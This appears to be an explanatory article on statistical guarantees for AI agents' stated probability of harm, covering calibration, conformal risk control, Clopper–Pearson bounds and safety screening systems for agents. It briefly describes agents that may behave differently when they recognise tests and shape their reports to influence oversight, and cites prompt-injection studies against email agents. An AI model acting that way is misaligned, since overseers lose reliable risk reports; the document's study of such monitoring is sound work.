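# Statistical guarantees on an AI's stated probability that its actions are safe

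## What a guarantee about a stated safety probability would say

An AI agent is a language model that acts as well as writes. It runs commands on a computer, edits files and sends messages. Before each action, its operator can ask it how likely the action is to be safe, and use the answer to decide whether to let the action through or hold it for a person to review. For example, a coding agent about to delete a directory of old log files to free disk space might state that it is 97% sure the command is safe. A statistical guarantee on that probability is a bound on how often such actions turn out unsafe, proved from past cases whose outcomes someone has checked. The guarantee is finite-sample if it holds for the actual number of checked cases, n, and not only in the limit as n grows.

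### The report and the harm label

The guarantee concerns harm, so the agent's report, p, is its stated probability that an action is unsafe. If the agent is 97% sure that a deletion is safe, p = 0.03. A person, a written rule or another model later assigns the harm label, Y, which is 1 if the action was unsafe and 0 if it was safe. The simplest policy releases an action without review whenever p is at or below a cut-off λ. The deletion would go ahead at λ = 0.05 but wait for review at λ = 0.01.

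The label necessarily comes late. An operator may find out within a minute, at the next audit, or never whether the directory held the only copy of last year's invoices. *Learn then Bet* (Chen, Chen and colleagues, 2026) includes this delay in its problem statement. A monitor must decide from the history so far, but the label, which is whether the run needed intervention, depends on the complete run. Hathidara (2026), in *Can an Agent Learn to Predict Its Own Failure?*, has an agent state its confidence at every step and labels each step with the outcome of the whole episode, so a sound step in a failed run counts as a failure. If the operator blocks an action, it has no outcome, and someone has to judge what it would have done.

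Reliable labels are also scarce in practice. Claude Code is a coding agent from the AI company Anthropic. Since August 2026, a classifier has by default reviewed its actions on most individual and team plans, instead of the user. The classifier is a separate model, so its judgment is not the agent's own report. According to Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026), users who review commands by hand approve 97% of them. These approvals are not reliable labels, because only 13.6% of 1,053 paid testers caught the one clearly dangerous command that Anthropic slipped into their sessions. To measure harm in real use, Anthropic had a model grade sessions afterwards, but only sessions that its safety pipeline had already flagged, from accounts that had opted in to data use, so actions in all other sessions have no Y.

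The labels that do exist are also sometimes wrong. In *An Analysis of Training-Free Self-Reported Confidence in Language Models*, Meyer, Rossi and colleagues (2026) asked two models 100 trivia questions each, then checked the automatic scoring by hand. It had marked four right answers from one model and three from the other as wrong, and an error like this makes a model that was confident in its right answer look overconfident.

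### Calibration and discrimination

A reporter, meaning the agent in its role as the source of p, is calibrated if among the actions that get report p the share that prove unsafe is p:

P(Y = 1 | p) = p.

The idea of calibration comes from weather forecasting (Gupta, Podkopaev and Ramdas, 2020, *Distribution-free binary classification*). If a forecaster is calibrated, it rains on 30% of the days when she forecasts a 30% chance of rain.

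No real reporter is perfectly calibrated, so researchers measure how far it falls short, most often with expected calibration error (ECE). They group actions by their reported probability of being unsafe, find the gap between the average report and the share of unsafe actions in each group, and average the gaps, weighting each by the group's size. The invented example below has 10,000 actions, of which 200 are unsafe.

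| Report p | Actions | Unsafe | Share unsafe | Gap | Gap × group's weight |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 8,000 | 80 | 0.010 | 0.000 | 0.0000 |
| 0.03 | 1,500 | 75 | 0.050 | 0.020 | 0.0030 |
| 0.10 | 500 | 45 | 0.090 | 0.010 | 0.0005 |
| All | 10,000 | 200 | 0.020 | | ECE = 0.0035 |

Even with an ECE as low as 0.0035, the operator reviewing the deletion command at p = 0.03 faces a 5% risk, not a 3% one. ECE can also be low because harm is rare. A reporter that stated p = 0 for every one of these actions would have an ECE of 0.02 while missing all 200 unsafe ones. Grouping reports can lower the measured ECE further. When reports vary continuously, an analyst has to put neighbouring values in one bin, and *Theoretical Foundations of Conformal Prediction* (Angelopoulos, Barber and Bates, 2024) gives an example where the true ECE is one half and the binned figure is arbitrarily close to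 zero.

A perfectly calibrated probability can still be useless for deciding which actions to stop. Suppose a reporter states p = 0.02, the base rate, for all 10,000 actions. Exactly 2% of them are unsafe, so its ECE is zero, which is better than that of the reporter in the table, but its stated probabilities don't help identify the 200 unsafe actions. Any cut-off at or above 0.02 releases every action, and any lower cut-off releases none. The literature on stated confidence repeatedly warns of this case. *CALIBER* (Finlay, Kurien and colleagues, 2026), for example, does not rely on ECE alone for this reason.

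The base-rate reporter lacks discrimination, the ability to rank unsafe actions above safe ones. Discrimination is commonly measured by AUROC, the probability that a randomly drawn unsafe action has a higher report than a randomly drawn safe one, with ties counting half. Random ranking scores 0.5 and perfect ranking scores 1. The base-rate reporter scores 0.5, and the reporter in the table scores about 0.71. A reporter can also discriminate well without being calibrated. If it stated 0.50 for every safe action and 0.51 for every unsafe one, its probabilities would be poorly calibrated, but flagging every action with a report above 0.50 would separate the two groups perfectly.

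Both failings turn up in real models, though the studies below asked about success or correctness, not harm. In *Agentic Uncertainty Reveals Agentic Overconfidence*, Kaddour, Patel and colleagues (2026) asked three models to judge finished attempts at 100 programming tasks, each made by an agent built on the same model. Gemini 3 Pro gave an average 77% chance of success, but only 22% of attempts succeeded. GPT-5.2-Codex gave 73% against an actual 35%, with an ECE of 0.42. A simple rescaling afterwards cut that ECE to 0.01, but rescaling that keeps the reports in the same order cannot raise the AUROC, which was 0.58. Shen (2026) proves the general point in *Provable Limits and Certified Deferral for Verbalized Uncertainty in Small Language Models*, writing that calibration supplies "semantics, not discrimination". *Do Language Models Know What Compelling Scientific Evidence Looks Like?* (2026)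 found the opposite failing. GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Opus 5 ranked supported hypotheses above unsupported ones fairly well (AUROC 0.737 and 0.752), but their stated probabilities were so poorly scaled that they did not significantly beat always giving the base rate on mean squared error.

### Three different promises

Someone who asks for a guarantee on the agent's 97% may want any of these:

- **The stated number is calibrated.** Among all actions with p = 0.03, 3% prove unsafe.
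- **The unsafe share among released actions stays under a budget α.** In symbols, P(Y = 1 | p ≤ λ) ≤ α. This share is the selective risk.
- **This particular action is safe with the stated probability.** Given everything about this command, on this machine, the chance of harm is 3%.

If the stated probabilities were perfectly calibrated, setting the cut-off λ to α would keep the budget, because no released group would have an unsafe share above α, and so neither would the whole. But the budget can also be kept without calibration. In the table, a cut-off of 0.03 releases 9,500 actions, of which 155 are unsafe. This selective risk of 1.6% is within a budget of 2%, even though the stated probability of 0.03 is wrong. An operator who only wants to keep the budget can therefore use reports that are meaningless as probabilities, provided that actions with low reports are mostly safe.

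A guarantee about a single action is much stronger than calibration, and it is probably what most people understand by "97% sure". Suppose a hundred commands all get p = 0.03. Ninety-seven of them list files and are harmless, and the other three wipe a production database. The stated probabilities are perfectly calibrated, but 0.03 is wrong for every individual command. Averages over real data can hide differences between groups in the same way. *Confidence Is Not a Promise* (2026) audited decision models in Portuguese and English. One model had an ECE of 0.045 over all the Portuguese cases but 0.312 over those that dealt with dates and times. Another model made 6 errors in 819 answers to which it gave a confidence of 0.97 or more. That is fewer errors than a confidence of 0.97 implies, but it doesn't show which six answers were wrong.

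### The risk budget and the chance of bad luck

An operator who wants the promise about released actions has to choose α, the highest rate of unsafe outcomes she accepts, say 1%. She then computes her cut-off from a calibration set of n labelled actions. Because that set is a random sample, it may contain too few unsafe actions with low reports, which would make the cut-off too lax. A guarantee therefore also has to specify how it accounts for this sampling error, and there are two common ways to do so.

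A guarantee on average bounds the mean of the true risk over all the calibration sets she might have drawn. *Conformal Risk Control* (2022) gives one of this kind. A high-probability guarantee adds a failure probability δ, the chance that the calibration set was unlucky and the certificate is false. Writing R(λ) for the true risk at cut-off λ, and λ̂ for the cut-off computed from the data, it has the form

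P(R(λ̂) ≤ α) ≥ 1 − δ,

which is in essence how *A Gentle Introduction to Conformal Prediction and Distribution-Free Uncertainty Quantification* (2021) states it. (Conformal methods, which set a cut-off from ranks or losses in the calibration set, usually give the average kind, and PAC bounds, for "probably approximately correct", the high-probability kind.)

The difference matters to anyone who will run one system from one calibration set. Suppose a hundred operators each have their own calibration set and a risk budget of 1%, and ninety end up with a true risk of 0.5% and ten with 5.5%. The mean is 1%, so the guarantee on average holds even though ten operators exceed their budget more than fivefold. A high-probability guarantee with δ = 0.05 rules this out because it limits each operator's chance of exceeding the budget to at most 5%, but it doesn't limit how far over budget an operator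 can go. The variation in true risk between calibration sets shrinks slowly as labelled cases are added. For the simplest conformal method, with a 1% target and 999 labelled cases, a formula that Angelopoulos and colleagues derive gives the true error rate a standard deviation of about 0.3 percentage points, so a true rate of 1.3% would not be unusual.

### What exchangeability asks

Any such guarantee needs some link between the cases already checked and the case to come. For example, an urn might hold 98 white balls and 2 red ones. If each ball is put back and the urn shaken before the next draw, the draws are independent and identically distributed (i.i.d.), meaning each has a 2% chance of red whatever came before. If the balls are not put back, the draws are no longer independent, since drawing a red ball makes another red less likely. But every order of the colours is still equally likely,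 so before any balls are drawn, the hundredth has the same 2% chance of being red as the first. Draws for which every order is equally likely are called exchangeable. If a new case is exchangeable with the checked cases, it is no more likely to be unusual than any of them.

Exchangeability is enough for the usual conformal guarantees, which hold on average. It is generally too weak for a guarantee with a δ, as the urn example shows. Once 99 balls have been drawn, they determine the colour of the last, so its chance of being red is either 0 or 1, never near 2%. Angelopoulos and colleagues therefore assume i.i.d. data when they prove high-probability bounds.

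For an agent, each data point is a report paired with its label. Exchangeability requires the agent's next action in use to come from the same source as the calibration set: the same model, a similar mix of tasks, the same way of arriving at p, and the same standard of harm. The agent's reports need not be honest or skillful. It can understate every risk by half, as long as it does so both in the calibration set and in use. Chen and colleagues' version of the assumption excludes systematic shifts between past and future runs but lets runs depend on one another.

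Ordinary operation easily breaks the match between tests and deployment. The developer updates the model, new customers bring new tasks, or an attacker learns which commands get through. Even rewording the request for a confidence makes a difference. Meyer and colleagues held the answers fixed, asked for the confidence again in equivalent words, and found that it crossed a cut-off of 0.8 for between 4% and 9% of the answers. Evaluation awareness, a model's ability to tell (or tendency to suspect) that it is being tested, could do more damage. If an agent behaves one way under test and another way in use, the test results come from a different distribution than its behavior in deployment, and collecting more of them does not help.

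### Four views and three questions of fact

There are four main views on what to do. The first is to certify a cut-off by treating the stated probability as only a score and using a calibration set to choose the cut-off λ so that the unsafe share stays under α. The second is to make no assumptions about the data and move the cut-off after each error, so that the long-run error rate ends up near its target. A third, sceptical view is that testing cannot certify an AI that recognises tests, because it may choose its reports and actions to influence how people treat it. The fourth is to make the AI honest first, by training it to state accurate probabilities, and only then ask what anyone can certify.

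Much of the disagreement is about three factual questions. The first is how much models know about the safety of their own actions. If their reports barely distinguish unsafe actions from safe ones, a valid certificate for a tight budget may release almost no actions. The second is whether models act the same in tests and in use. Certifying a cut-off from test cases depends on this, and the sceptics doubt it. The third is whether anyone can count rare harms, since a strict budget requires a great many labels, and labels come late, wrong or not at all.

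## View one: certify a cut-off on the report

On the first view, an operator should treat an agent's stated probability of harm as a score, without assuming that it is accurate as a probability. A doctor can similarly use a blood marker to decide which patients to send home without knowing why illness raises it. She needs records showing that most past patients with low readings did well, and future patients must resemble past ones.

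The guarantees in this section don't require the agent to be honest, calibrated or able to explain itself. They would hold even if its reports were random, although the operator could then release fewer actions. The proofs make no assumption about how the model works, so they also apply to future models, and anyone with the list of reports and labels can check the calculation.

The operator needs a set of labelled cases like the ones the agent will face in use. She doesn't have one if the agent behaves differently when it recognises a test. Three procedures turn such a set into a cut-off. Each bounds a different quantity, so an operator who confuses them can take on far more risk than she realises.

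### Ranks among the unsafe actions

The simplest procedure uses only the unsafe cases. It comes from conformal prediction, which Vladimir Vovk and collaborators developed from the late 1990s. The operator collects m calibration actions that proved unsafe and computes k = ⌊α(m + 1)⌋, which is α(m + 1) rounded down. She then releases a new action only if its report is below the k-th smallest report among the calibration actions. If k is zero, she releases nothing.

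Suppose she has 199 unsafe actions and will let at most 5% of unsafe actions through, so k = 10. If the tenth-lowest report on her list is 0.04, she releases actions with p below 0.04. Now suppose the agent's next action is unsafe. Adding its report to the list makes 200 reports, and under exchangeability the new one is equally likely to take any of the 200 places. It falls below the old tenth-lowest report only if it takes one of the ten lowest places, which has a chance of 10/200, or 5%. In general the chance is k/(m + 1), which is never more than α. Ties, which are common because models often report round numbers, can only lower this chance.

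By the same arithmetic, a strict budget requires a lot of data. k is zero unless α(m + 1) is at least 1, so for α = 1%, m must be at least 99. With exactly 99 unsafe cases, k = 1, and the operator may release only actions whose reports are lower than all 99. A single destructive command that the agent rated at p = 0 would then stop all releases. If 2% of actions are unsafe, the operator has to label about 5,000 actions to find 99 unsafe ones.

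The guarantee is a bound on the share of unsafe actions that get through:

P(released | Y = 1) ≤ α.

The guarantee doesn't depend on how common unsafe actions are. If attackers start sending ten times as many malicious requests of the same kinds, the rule still releases at most 5% of the resulting unsafe actions on average. But the guarantee gives the operator little information about the released actions. Suppose half of all proposed actions are unsafe and the reports are random. The rule then releases about 5% of both the unsafe and the safe actions, so half of the released actions are unsafe.

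### Conformal risk control

Conformal risk control uses all n calibration actions, safe and unsafe. For each possible cut-off λ, the operator counts the calibration actions that she would have released and that proved unsafe. She then takes the largest λ for which

(unsafe releases + 1) / (n + 1) ≤ α.

With n = 1,000 and α = 1%, the number of unsafe releases plus one can be at most 10.01, so she can allow nine unsafe releases. She raises the cut-off until the next step would allow a tenth unsafe release. Stated probabilities cluster on round numbers, so the simplest method is to search a list of cut-offs that she fixed in advance, such as every whole percentage point.

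*Conformal Risk Control* proves the bound by first supposing that the operator knows the next action's label and pools that action with her n calibration cases. From the pool of n + 1, she could find the largest cut-off λ′ at which unsafe releases make up at most α of the pool. Shuffling the pool would not change λ′. Under exchangeability the next action is equally likely to be any member of the pool, so its chance of being an unsafe release at λ′ is at most α. In reality she doesn't know the label, so she assumes that the next action is unsafe and that she releases it, which puts the extra 1 in the numerator. This worst-case assumption can only make her actual cut-off λ̂ lower than or equal to λ′. Lowering a cut-off never adds an unsafe release, so the bound also holds at λ̂.

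If she runs the same calculation on the unsafe cases alone, she gets the rank rule again. This is an instance of a general result in the textbook by Angelopoulos and colleagues, that conformal prediction is a special case of conformal risk control.

The quantity that this procedure bounds is easy to misread. It is

P(released and Y = 1) ≤ α,

the unsafe releases as a share of all the actions the agent proposes, including those the operator holds back. It is not the selective risk, the unsafe share of what she releases. Suppose that at her chosen cut-off she would have released only 100 of the 1,000 calibration actions, nine of them unsafe. The calculation gives 10/1,001, just under 1%, so she meets her budget, yet 9% of what she released was unsafe. Conversely, if only 0.5% of proposed actions are unsafe, a budget of 1% will usually let her release everything.

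Feng, Du and colleagues (2026) misstate the guarantee for *CORA*, a system that screens the actions of phone agents. They write that α = 0.01 ensures that on average "no more than 1% of autonomous actions are harmful", but their formula averages the loss over all proposed actions, including those the system stops.

The same procedure can't guarantee a limit on the selective risk itself, because the last step of the proof fails. Raising the cut-off never reduces the number of unsafe releases, but it can raise or lower the selective risk, so a lower cut-off isn't always safer by this measure. For example, if one of the first ten releases is unsafe, the selective risk is 10%, and it falls to 1% if a higher cut-off adds ninety safe releases. *Conformal Risk Control* shows that for losses that can move in either direction, the procedure can exceed its budget by almost any amount.

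Angelopoulos (2026), in *Conformal Risk Control for Non-Monotonic Losses*, partly repairs this by adding a penalty for instability. Let K be the largest number of places that the cut-off moves along the ranked list of reports when the operator drops a single case. The penalty is

2 × max(α, 1 − α) × E[K] / (n + 1).

With α = 1%, n = 1,000 and an average K of 5, it comes to about one percentage point, which doubles the budget even for an operator who releases nearly everything. K is small when the reports rank actions well. The operator has to estimate K by resampling her own data, so in practice the certificate depends partly on that estimate.

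The original procedure can be tightened only slightly for the quantity it does bound. With i.i.d. data, no ties and enough harm for the budget to limit the cut-off, its true rate is on average at least α − 2/(n + 1), or about 0.8% in the example with 1,000 cases. *A uniform improvement to conformal risk control via a generalization of e-closure* (2026) shows how to improve any valid rule of this type while still assuming only exchangeability. In the example, this could gain at most about 0.2 percentage points.

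### The Clopper–Pearson bound

An operator who wants to control the selective risk, and wants the guarantee to hold for her own calibration set instead of on average over many, can use a textbook confidence limit for a proportion. Suppose she fixes a cut-off before looking at any labels. At that cut-off she would have released N of her calibration actions, and u of them proved unsafe. If the data are i.i.d., u follows a binomial distribution with N trials and an unknown chance R, the true selective risk. The Clopper–Pearson upper bound U is the value of R at which a count of u or lower would have had a probability of exactly δ:

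Σ (from j = 0 to u) C(N, j) Uʲ (1 − U)ᴺ⁻ʲ = δ.

If the true risk were above U, a count this low would have probability below δ. So, with probability at least 1 − δ over the draw of the calibration set, the true risk is at most U.

For example, if 2 of 500 released actions are unsafe, the observed rate is 0.4%. At δ = 0.05 the bound is about 1.25%, so the operator can certify a budget of 1.5%.

That holds for one cut-off chosen in advance. In practice she will try several and keep the most permissive one that passes. Each bound has a chance of up to δ of being false, so if she tries 20 cut-offs, the chance that at least one bound is false could be as high as 20δ. The standard correction is to compute each bound at δ/20, which keeps that chance at or below δ. With δ/20 = 0.0025, the same 2 in 500 gives a bound of about 2.0%, and she can no longer certify 1.5%.

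*When Can Conformal Risk Control Certify LLM Outputs?* (Kotte, 2026) avoids this problem by testing the cut-offs in a fixed order, from strictest to loosest, each at the full δ, and stopping at the first failure. The scan can issue a false certificate only if it passes the first cut-off in the order whose true risk is over budget, which happens with probability at most δ. But the strictest cut-offs release few actions, and a few dozen releases are too few to pass a tight budget even if all of them were safe. The operator therefore has to start the scan at a cut-off that releases enough actions, and choose it without looking at the labels.

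The invented reporter from the previous section shows how far apart the three procedures can be. Used as a calibration set, its 10,000 labelled actions, 200 of them unsafe, give these results:

| Procedure | What stays at or below α | Type of guarantee | Released at α = 2% | Released at α = 1% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ranks among unsafe actions | Share of unsafe actions released | On average | 0 | 0 |
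| Conformal risk control | Unsafe releases as a share of all actions | On average | 9,500 | 8,000 |
| Clopper–Pearson, δ = 0.05, three cut-offs | Unsafe share of released actions | With probability 1 − δ | 9,500 | 0 |

The rank rule releases nothing because 80 of the 200 unsafe actions have the lowest report the AI gives, and it would still release nothing unless α were above 40%. The Clopper–Pearson bound also allows no releases at α = 1%, because the unsafe share at the strictest cut-off is exactly 1%, which leaves no margin for sampling error.

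### What stated confidence has earned so far

Shen applied the Clopper–Pearson procedure to confidence that models state in words. Eleven small open-weight models, with 0.5 to 14 billion parameters, answered multiple-choice questions and gave a whole-number confidence with each answer. These models are far weaker than the agents that companies now deploy. The questions came from ARC-Challenge (grade-school science) and TruthfulQA (questions built around common misconceptions), so the experiment measured the correctness of answers rather than the safety of actions. Shen used 200 questions from each set for calibration, with δ = 0.05 and a correction for the number of cut-offs.

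Three of the 22 pairs of model and question set received a certificate with an error budget of 20%, and none did with a budget of 10%.

| Certified pair | Questions answered without deferring | Error rate on those |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-14B, ARC-Challenge | 99.8% | 8.1% |
| Qwen2.5-7B, ARC-Challenge | 93.3% | 10.8% |
| Qwen2.5-14B, TruthfulQA | 43.6% | 14.2% |

The stated confidence made little difference in the two ARC-Challenge pairs. The 14-billion-parameter model was right on 91.8% of all the science questions, so it met the error budget while answering nearly all of them. The cut-off had a sizeable effect only on TruthfulQA, where it lowered the error rate from 21.5% to 14.2% by deferring more than half of the questions.

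Sample size explains part of the failure at 10%. A model that is wrong 8% of the time will make about 16 errors in 200 questions, which gives a Clopper–Pearson bound of about 12% even before any correction. More questions could bring the bound below 10%, but they would not improve the ranking, which was weak throughout. The AUROC for telling right answers from wrong ones was near 0.5 for the models under 2 billion parameters and reached only 0.66 for the best model.

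Shen also applied cut-offs chosen on the science questions to TruthfulQA. All five models tested this way went over the 20% budget, by 1.3 to 30.6 percentage points. Recalibrating the stated numbers for each task brought one model close to budget but left another almost 30 points over. A certificate from one kind of task can't be carried over to another, as expected from the exchangeability assumption.

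### How much the operator must hold back

Some budgets are out of reach unless the operator holds back many actions, however much data she has. Let μ be the base risk, the share of all proposed actions that are unsafe, and let h be the share she holds back. Every unsafe action is either released or held back. To keep the selective risk at α, the unsafe releases can make up at most α(1 − h) of all actions. The unsafe actions she holds back can make up at most h, since at worst everything she holds back is unsafe. So

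μ ≤ α(1 − h) + h, which rearranges to h ≥ (μ − α)/(1 − α).

Kotte proves this floor in a slightly more general form. If 5% of an agent's proposed actions are unsafe and the budget allows 1% of the actions let through to be unsafe, the operator must hold back at least 0.04/0.99, or about 4%, of all proposed actions. For example, if 500 of 10,000 proposed actions are unsafe and the operator holds back 405 of those, 95 unsafe actions remain among the other 9,595, which is just under 1%.

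The operator reaches the floor only if every action she holds back is unsafe, which requires the reports to rank actions perfectly at the cut-off. If the reports carry no information and μ is above α, any group she releases is as risky as the whole, so she has to hold back everything. Real reporters fall in between. For the invented reporter, with a base risk of 2% and a budget of 1%, the floor is about 1% of actions, but its rankings are so coarse that she has to hold back 20%.

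Kotte's examples come from models that extract names and other facts from text, so the risk is again error, not harm. On one dataset, a model with 72 billion parameters had a base risk of 24%. To meet a 10% budget, it must withhold at least 15.6% of its outputs, and a 3-billion-parameter model with a base risk of 42% must withhold at least 35.6%. Across 716 combinations of model, dataset, score and budget at strict targets, the tests certified between 51 and 80, depending on which statistical bound Kotte used. None of the scores was a confidence the model stated in words.

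An operator can therefore estimate μ from a modest sample to check whether a budget is realistic before collecting a full calibration set. Actions that are held back go to a reviewer, who may approve harmful ones, and the certificate doesn't cover those approvals. In Anthropic's test of people reviewing commands by hand, most reviewers approved the dangerous command.

### Uses in safety

Five recent systems apply these procedures, or close variants of them, to safety. None uses the agent's own stated probability of harm as its score. An operator could substitute that probability in most of the systems without changing the proof, but the measured results would not apply to the new score.

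CORA comes closest to the case of an agent about to delete a directory. A separate model, the Guardian, scores the risk of each tap or keystroke that a phone agent proposes, and conformal risk control sets the cut-off. Steps that score above the cut-off go to another model, which decides whether to ask the user, make the agent reconsider or abort. On 150 tasks designed to lead to harm, Feng and colleagues report a harm rate of 4.4% with CORA, slightly above the 3.6% of the AutoGLM agent without it, but the rate of correct handling rose from 44% to 80%. The rate of needless interventions was 19% on these tasks and 0.4% on 150 ordinary ones. These figures don't test the guarantee, because the test tasks came from a different source than the calibration data. In a separate experiment with 1,075 calibration cases, the system kept the risk well below a limit of 5%.

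A budget for whole actions can hide harm that falls on one small part of them. In *Beyond Aggregate Risk*, Rahman, Rahman and colleagues (2026) studied agents that read emails and web pages in which an attacker has planted instructions. Text from an email may shape the body of a reply, but it should never set the recipient or a password. Recipients, payment accounts and other targets made up about 12% of the fields in the agents' tool calls, so an overall budget of 1% would allow violations in about 8% of these target fields. In one benchmark, controlling the overall rate under a 10% budget kept violations to 2.9% overall but let through every attacked target field.

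Rahman and colleagues address this by running conformal risk control separately for each kind of field. They score a field by how much more closely it resembles the untrusted text than the user's request. With a budget of 1%, violations in target fields fell to between 0.0% and 0.3% across six models, but the score in that comparison was computed using the attacker's text, which a real operator would not have. With n calibration examples of a given kind, the smallest budget the method can certify is 1/(n + 1), so 1% again requires 99 examples, and there were at most 22 for credential fields. They therefore had to pool the rarest kinds, which gives up the separate guarantee for the fields where a mistake might do the most damage.

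*Conformal Arbitrage* (Overman and Bayati, 2025) is an almost extreme example of the idea that any score will do, because its score was meant to ignore safety. For each prompt, GPT-4.1 was told to score two candidate replies on helpfulness alone. If the gap between the scores was large enough, the system sent the more helpful reply. Otherwise a guardian chose the less harmful one. Conformal risk control set the required gap so that the expected loss on a safety measure stayed within α. The reported loss is how much worse the chosen reply was than the safer one, on a severity scale from 0 to 3, so α = 0.10 means an average loss of up to a tenth of a grade per prompt, not that 10% of replies can be unsafe.

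The method kept the average loss within α at every level tested. At α = 0.10, the average loss was 0.080, compared with 0.676 when GPT-4.1 chose alone, but the guardian had to decide 91.8% of the prompts. Ordinary traffic would probably need the guardian less, because the test included only pairs where the more helpful reply was the more harmful one. The guardian also always picked correctly because it used the human severity labels, and no deployed reviewer could match that accuracy.

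C-SafeGen, by Kang, Chen and Li (2026), uses a guardrail model's probability that a reply is unsafe as both the score and the harm label, so this probability is the risk it certifies. The guardrail, trained to recognise unsafe text, checks each claim as the language model writes the reply, and the system rewrites any claim that looks too risky. The proof uses inequalities for averages, so it supports a high-probability bound on the average risk, although the theorem is worded as a bound on each reply. On two sets of harmful requests, with attack text added to make the models comply, the measured risk stayed below the nominal limit of 0.10 at every certified setting. No person judged the replies for this result. If the guardrail cannot recognise some kind of harm, that harm counts as zero in both the calibration and the test, and the certificate still holds.

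*SafeCommit* (Akewar and Ranjan, 2026) scores possible states of the world instead of actions. Suppose an agent remembers that a directory holds only temporary files. The memory may still be right, or someone may since have moved shared results there. The system lists such possibilities, scores how badly each fits the evidence, and discards those that score worse than a cut-off. It sets the cut-off from the ranked scores of past cases where the truth is known, so that the true state survives with probability at least 1 − α. It deletes the directory only if this is safe in every state that remains. If the true state is among them, the deletion is safe, so the chance that the system commits to an unsafe action is at most α.

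When the remaining states disagree, the agent can run a harmless check, such as looking up who owns the directory, before it gives up and asks a person. In a simulator with α = 5%, an agent that acted on the single most likely state took unsafe actions in 41.2% of episodes. Acting only when every remaining state agreed cut this to 2.5%, but the agent completed only 44.7% of its tasks. Allowing up to two checks raised completion to 97.4%, with unsafe actions in 2.6% of episodes.

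The simulator always put the true state on the list, but a real system may omit it. If that happens with probability β, the bound rises to α + β. When Akewar and Ranjan left the true state out about 10% of the time, unsafe actions rose to 10.1%, twice the target, and better calibration could not have helped. The bound also applies to only one commitment at a time. If an agent makes twenty in a single task, each with a 5% limit, the limits add up to 100%, so there is no useful guarantee for the whole task.

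## Guarantees for the stated number and for single actions

An operator who has certified a cut-off knows roughly how often the actions she releases go wrong, but not whether the agent's probabilities are right. Sometimes she needs the probability itself, for example to weigh the risk of a deletion against the delay to a customer if a reviewer has to check it. She then wants to know that 3% of the actions with p = 0.03 are unsafe or, better, that this particular deletion has a 3% chance of doing harm.

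Calibration can have a finite-sample guarantee, but this usually requires many labels and a correction that replaces the agent's stated probability with another number. No method can usefully guarantee the risk of a single new action without assuming something about how risk varies from one action to the next. An operator can instead get a guarantee for each of several groups of actions that she defines in advance.

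### Why calibration needs bins

Suppose an agent states probabilities so precisely that no two actions ever get the same one. If the deletion gets 0.0312, the operator has no past cases from which to estimate how often actions at exactly 0.0312 are unsafe.

She cannot work out from her data how likely the next action is to be unsafe, because two different sources would produce the same kind of data. In one, every action has a 50% chance of being unsafe, whatever its report. In the other, each report has a fixed label, and the labels follow no pattern. For example, every action with a report of 0.0312 is unsafe and every action with a report of 0.0313 is safe. Either way, she sees a list of distinct reports, about half of them labeled "unsafe". But the right probability for the next action is 0.5 under the first source and either 0 or 1 under the second. A method that must work for both has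 to give a range that includes 0.5 and at least one of 0 and 1.

Gupta and colleagues turn this into a theorem about intervals for the unsafe share at a given report. Suppose the interval must contain the true share with probability 1 − δ for every possible data source, and reports can vary continuously. Then, for any number of labels n, the interval's average width is at least 0.5 − δ for some source. A correction that is accurate to within ε gives an interval of width 2ε, so at δ = 0.1 no number of labels can bring ε below 20 percentage points. A correction that always maps different reports to different outputs therefore cannot carry a useful guarantee of calibration without assumptions about the data. Two popular corrections, temperature scaling and Platt scaling, have this limitation.

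The remedy is to give many actions the same output, so that their outcomes can be counted together. In *Can a calibration metric be both testable and actionable?*, Rossellini, Soloff and colleagues (2025) prove that, for finite samples, any procedure that guarantees a low expected calibration error for every data source must produce outputs that mostly fall on at most n² distinct values when labels are noisy.

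Language models partly avoid the problem because they tend to state round numbers. The models in Shen's experiment used an average of about 20 different confidence levels each. An operator can check each value separately if she has enough labels for it. But a simple formula can still fail to correct such reports. Rossellini and colleagues construct a reporter with only four possible reports that Platt scaling leaves miscalibrated even with unlimited data.

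### What histogram binning guarantees

The standard correction with a guarantee is histogram binning, which Zadrozny and Elkan proposed in 2001. The operator sorts her n calibration actions by report and cuts the list into B bins of equal size. In each bin she computes the share of actions that proved unsafe. For a new action, the corrected probability is the share in the bin that contains its report.

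Gupta and Ramdas (2021), in *Distribution-free calibration guarantees for histogram binning without sample splitting*, prove that with i.i.d. data and no ties, the corrected probability in every bin is within ε of the bin's true unsafe share, with probability at least 1 − δ, where

ε = √( ln(2B/δ) / (2(⌊n/B⌋ − 1)) ).

The proof is difficult because the operator uses the same data to place the edges of the bins and to compute the shares. Gupta and Ramdas leave the cases that mark the edges out of the averages, which is why the formula subtracts 1. Once the edges are known, the other cases in a bin behave like independent draws from that bin, so Hoeffding's inequality, a standard bound for averages, limits the error. Splitting δ among the B bins puts B inside the logarithm. If reports tie, a small random adjustment separates them.

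With 1,000 labels, 10 bins and δ = 0.1, each bin has at least 99 usable cases and ln(200) is about 5.30. The bound is therefore √(5.30/198), or 16.4 percentage points. Suppose the 0.03 reported for the deletion falls in a bin where 5 of 99 cases were unsafe. The corrected probability is 5%, but the guarantee only places the bin's true share of unsafe cases between 0 and 21%.

Error bounds in percentage points at δ = 0.1, with the number of labels that brings the bound down to one point:

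| Bins | n = 1,000 | n = 10,000 | n = 100,000 | Labels for a bound of 1 point |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 10.8 | 3.4 | 1.1 | about 115,000 |
| 10 | 16.4 | 5.1 | 1.6 | about 265,000 |
| 20 | 24.7 | 7.7 | 2.4 | about 599,000 |

Fewer bins give a tighter bound but a cruder correction. With a single bin, every action simply gets the base rate.

These figures allow for the worst case, in which about half the actions in a bin are unsafe. When harm is rare, the unsafe share varies less from sample to sample, so the operator needs fewer labels. Gupta and colleagues give a bound that uses the variance observed in each bin. If 3% of the actions in one of ten bins fixed in advance are unsafe, that bound narrows to one percentage point with about 6,300 labels in the bin instead of 26,500. An exact Clopper–Pearson interval needs only about 3,000. Even with the exact interval, ten such bins would take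 about 30,000 labels, and an error of one point is a third of the 3% that the operator is trying to verify.

The error can also stay small on real data with fewer labels than the proof requires. On records of credit-card defaults, Gupta and Ramdas found that 500 labels and ten bins were enough to keep the error within 10 points for 90% of cases. Their theorem requires 1,500 labels for that slightly weaker guarantee.

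The operator gets a guarantee on the bin's average. The agent's stated 0.03 only determines the bin, and the guarantee applies to the 5% that replaces it. If the bin runs from 0.02 to 0.04, deletions that the agent put at 0.021 and 0.039 get the same corrected probability. The agent may have had good reason to separate them, but the guarantee covers only the two kinds of action taken together.

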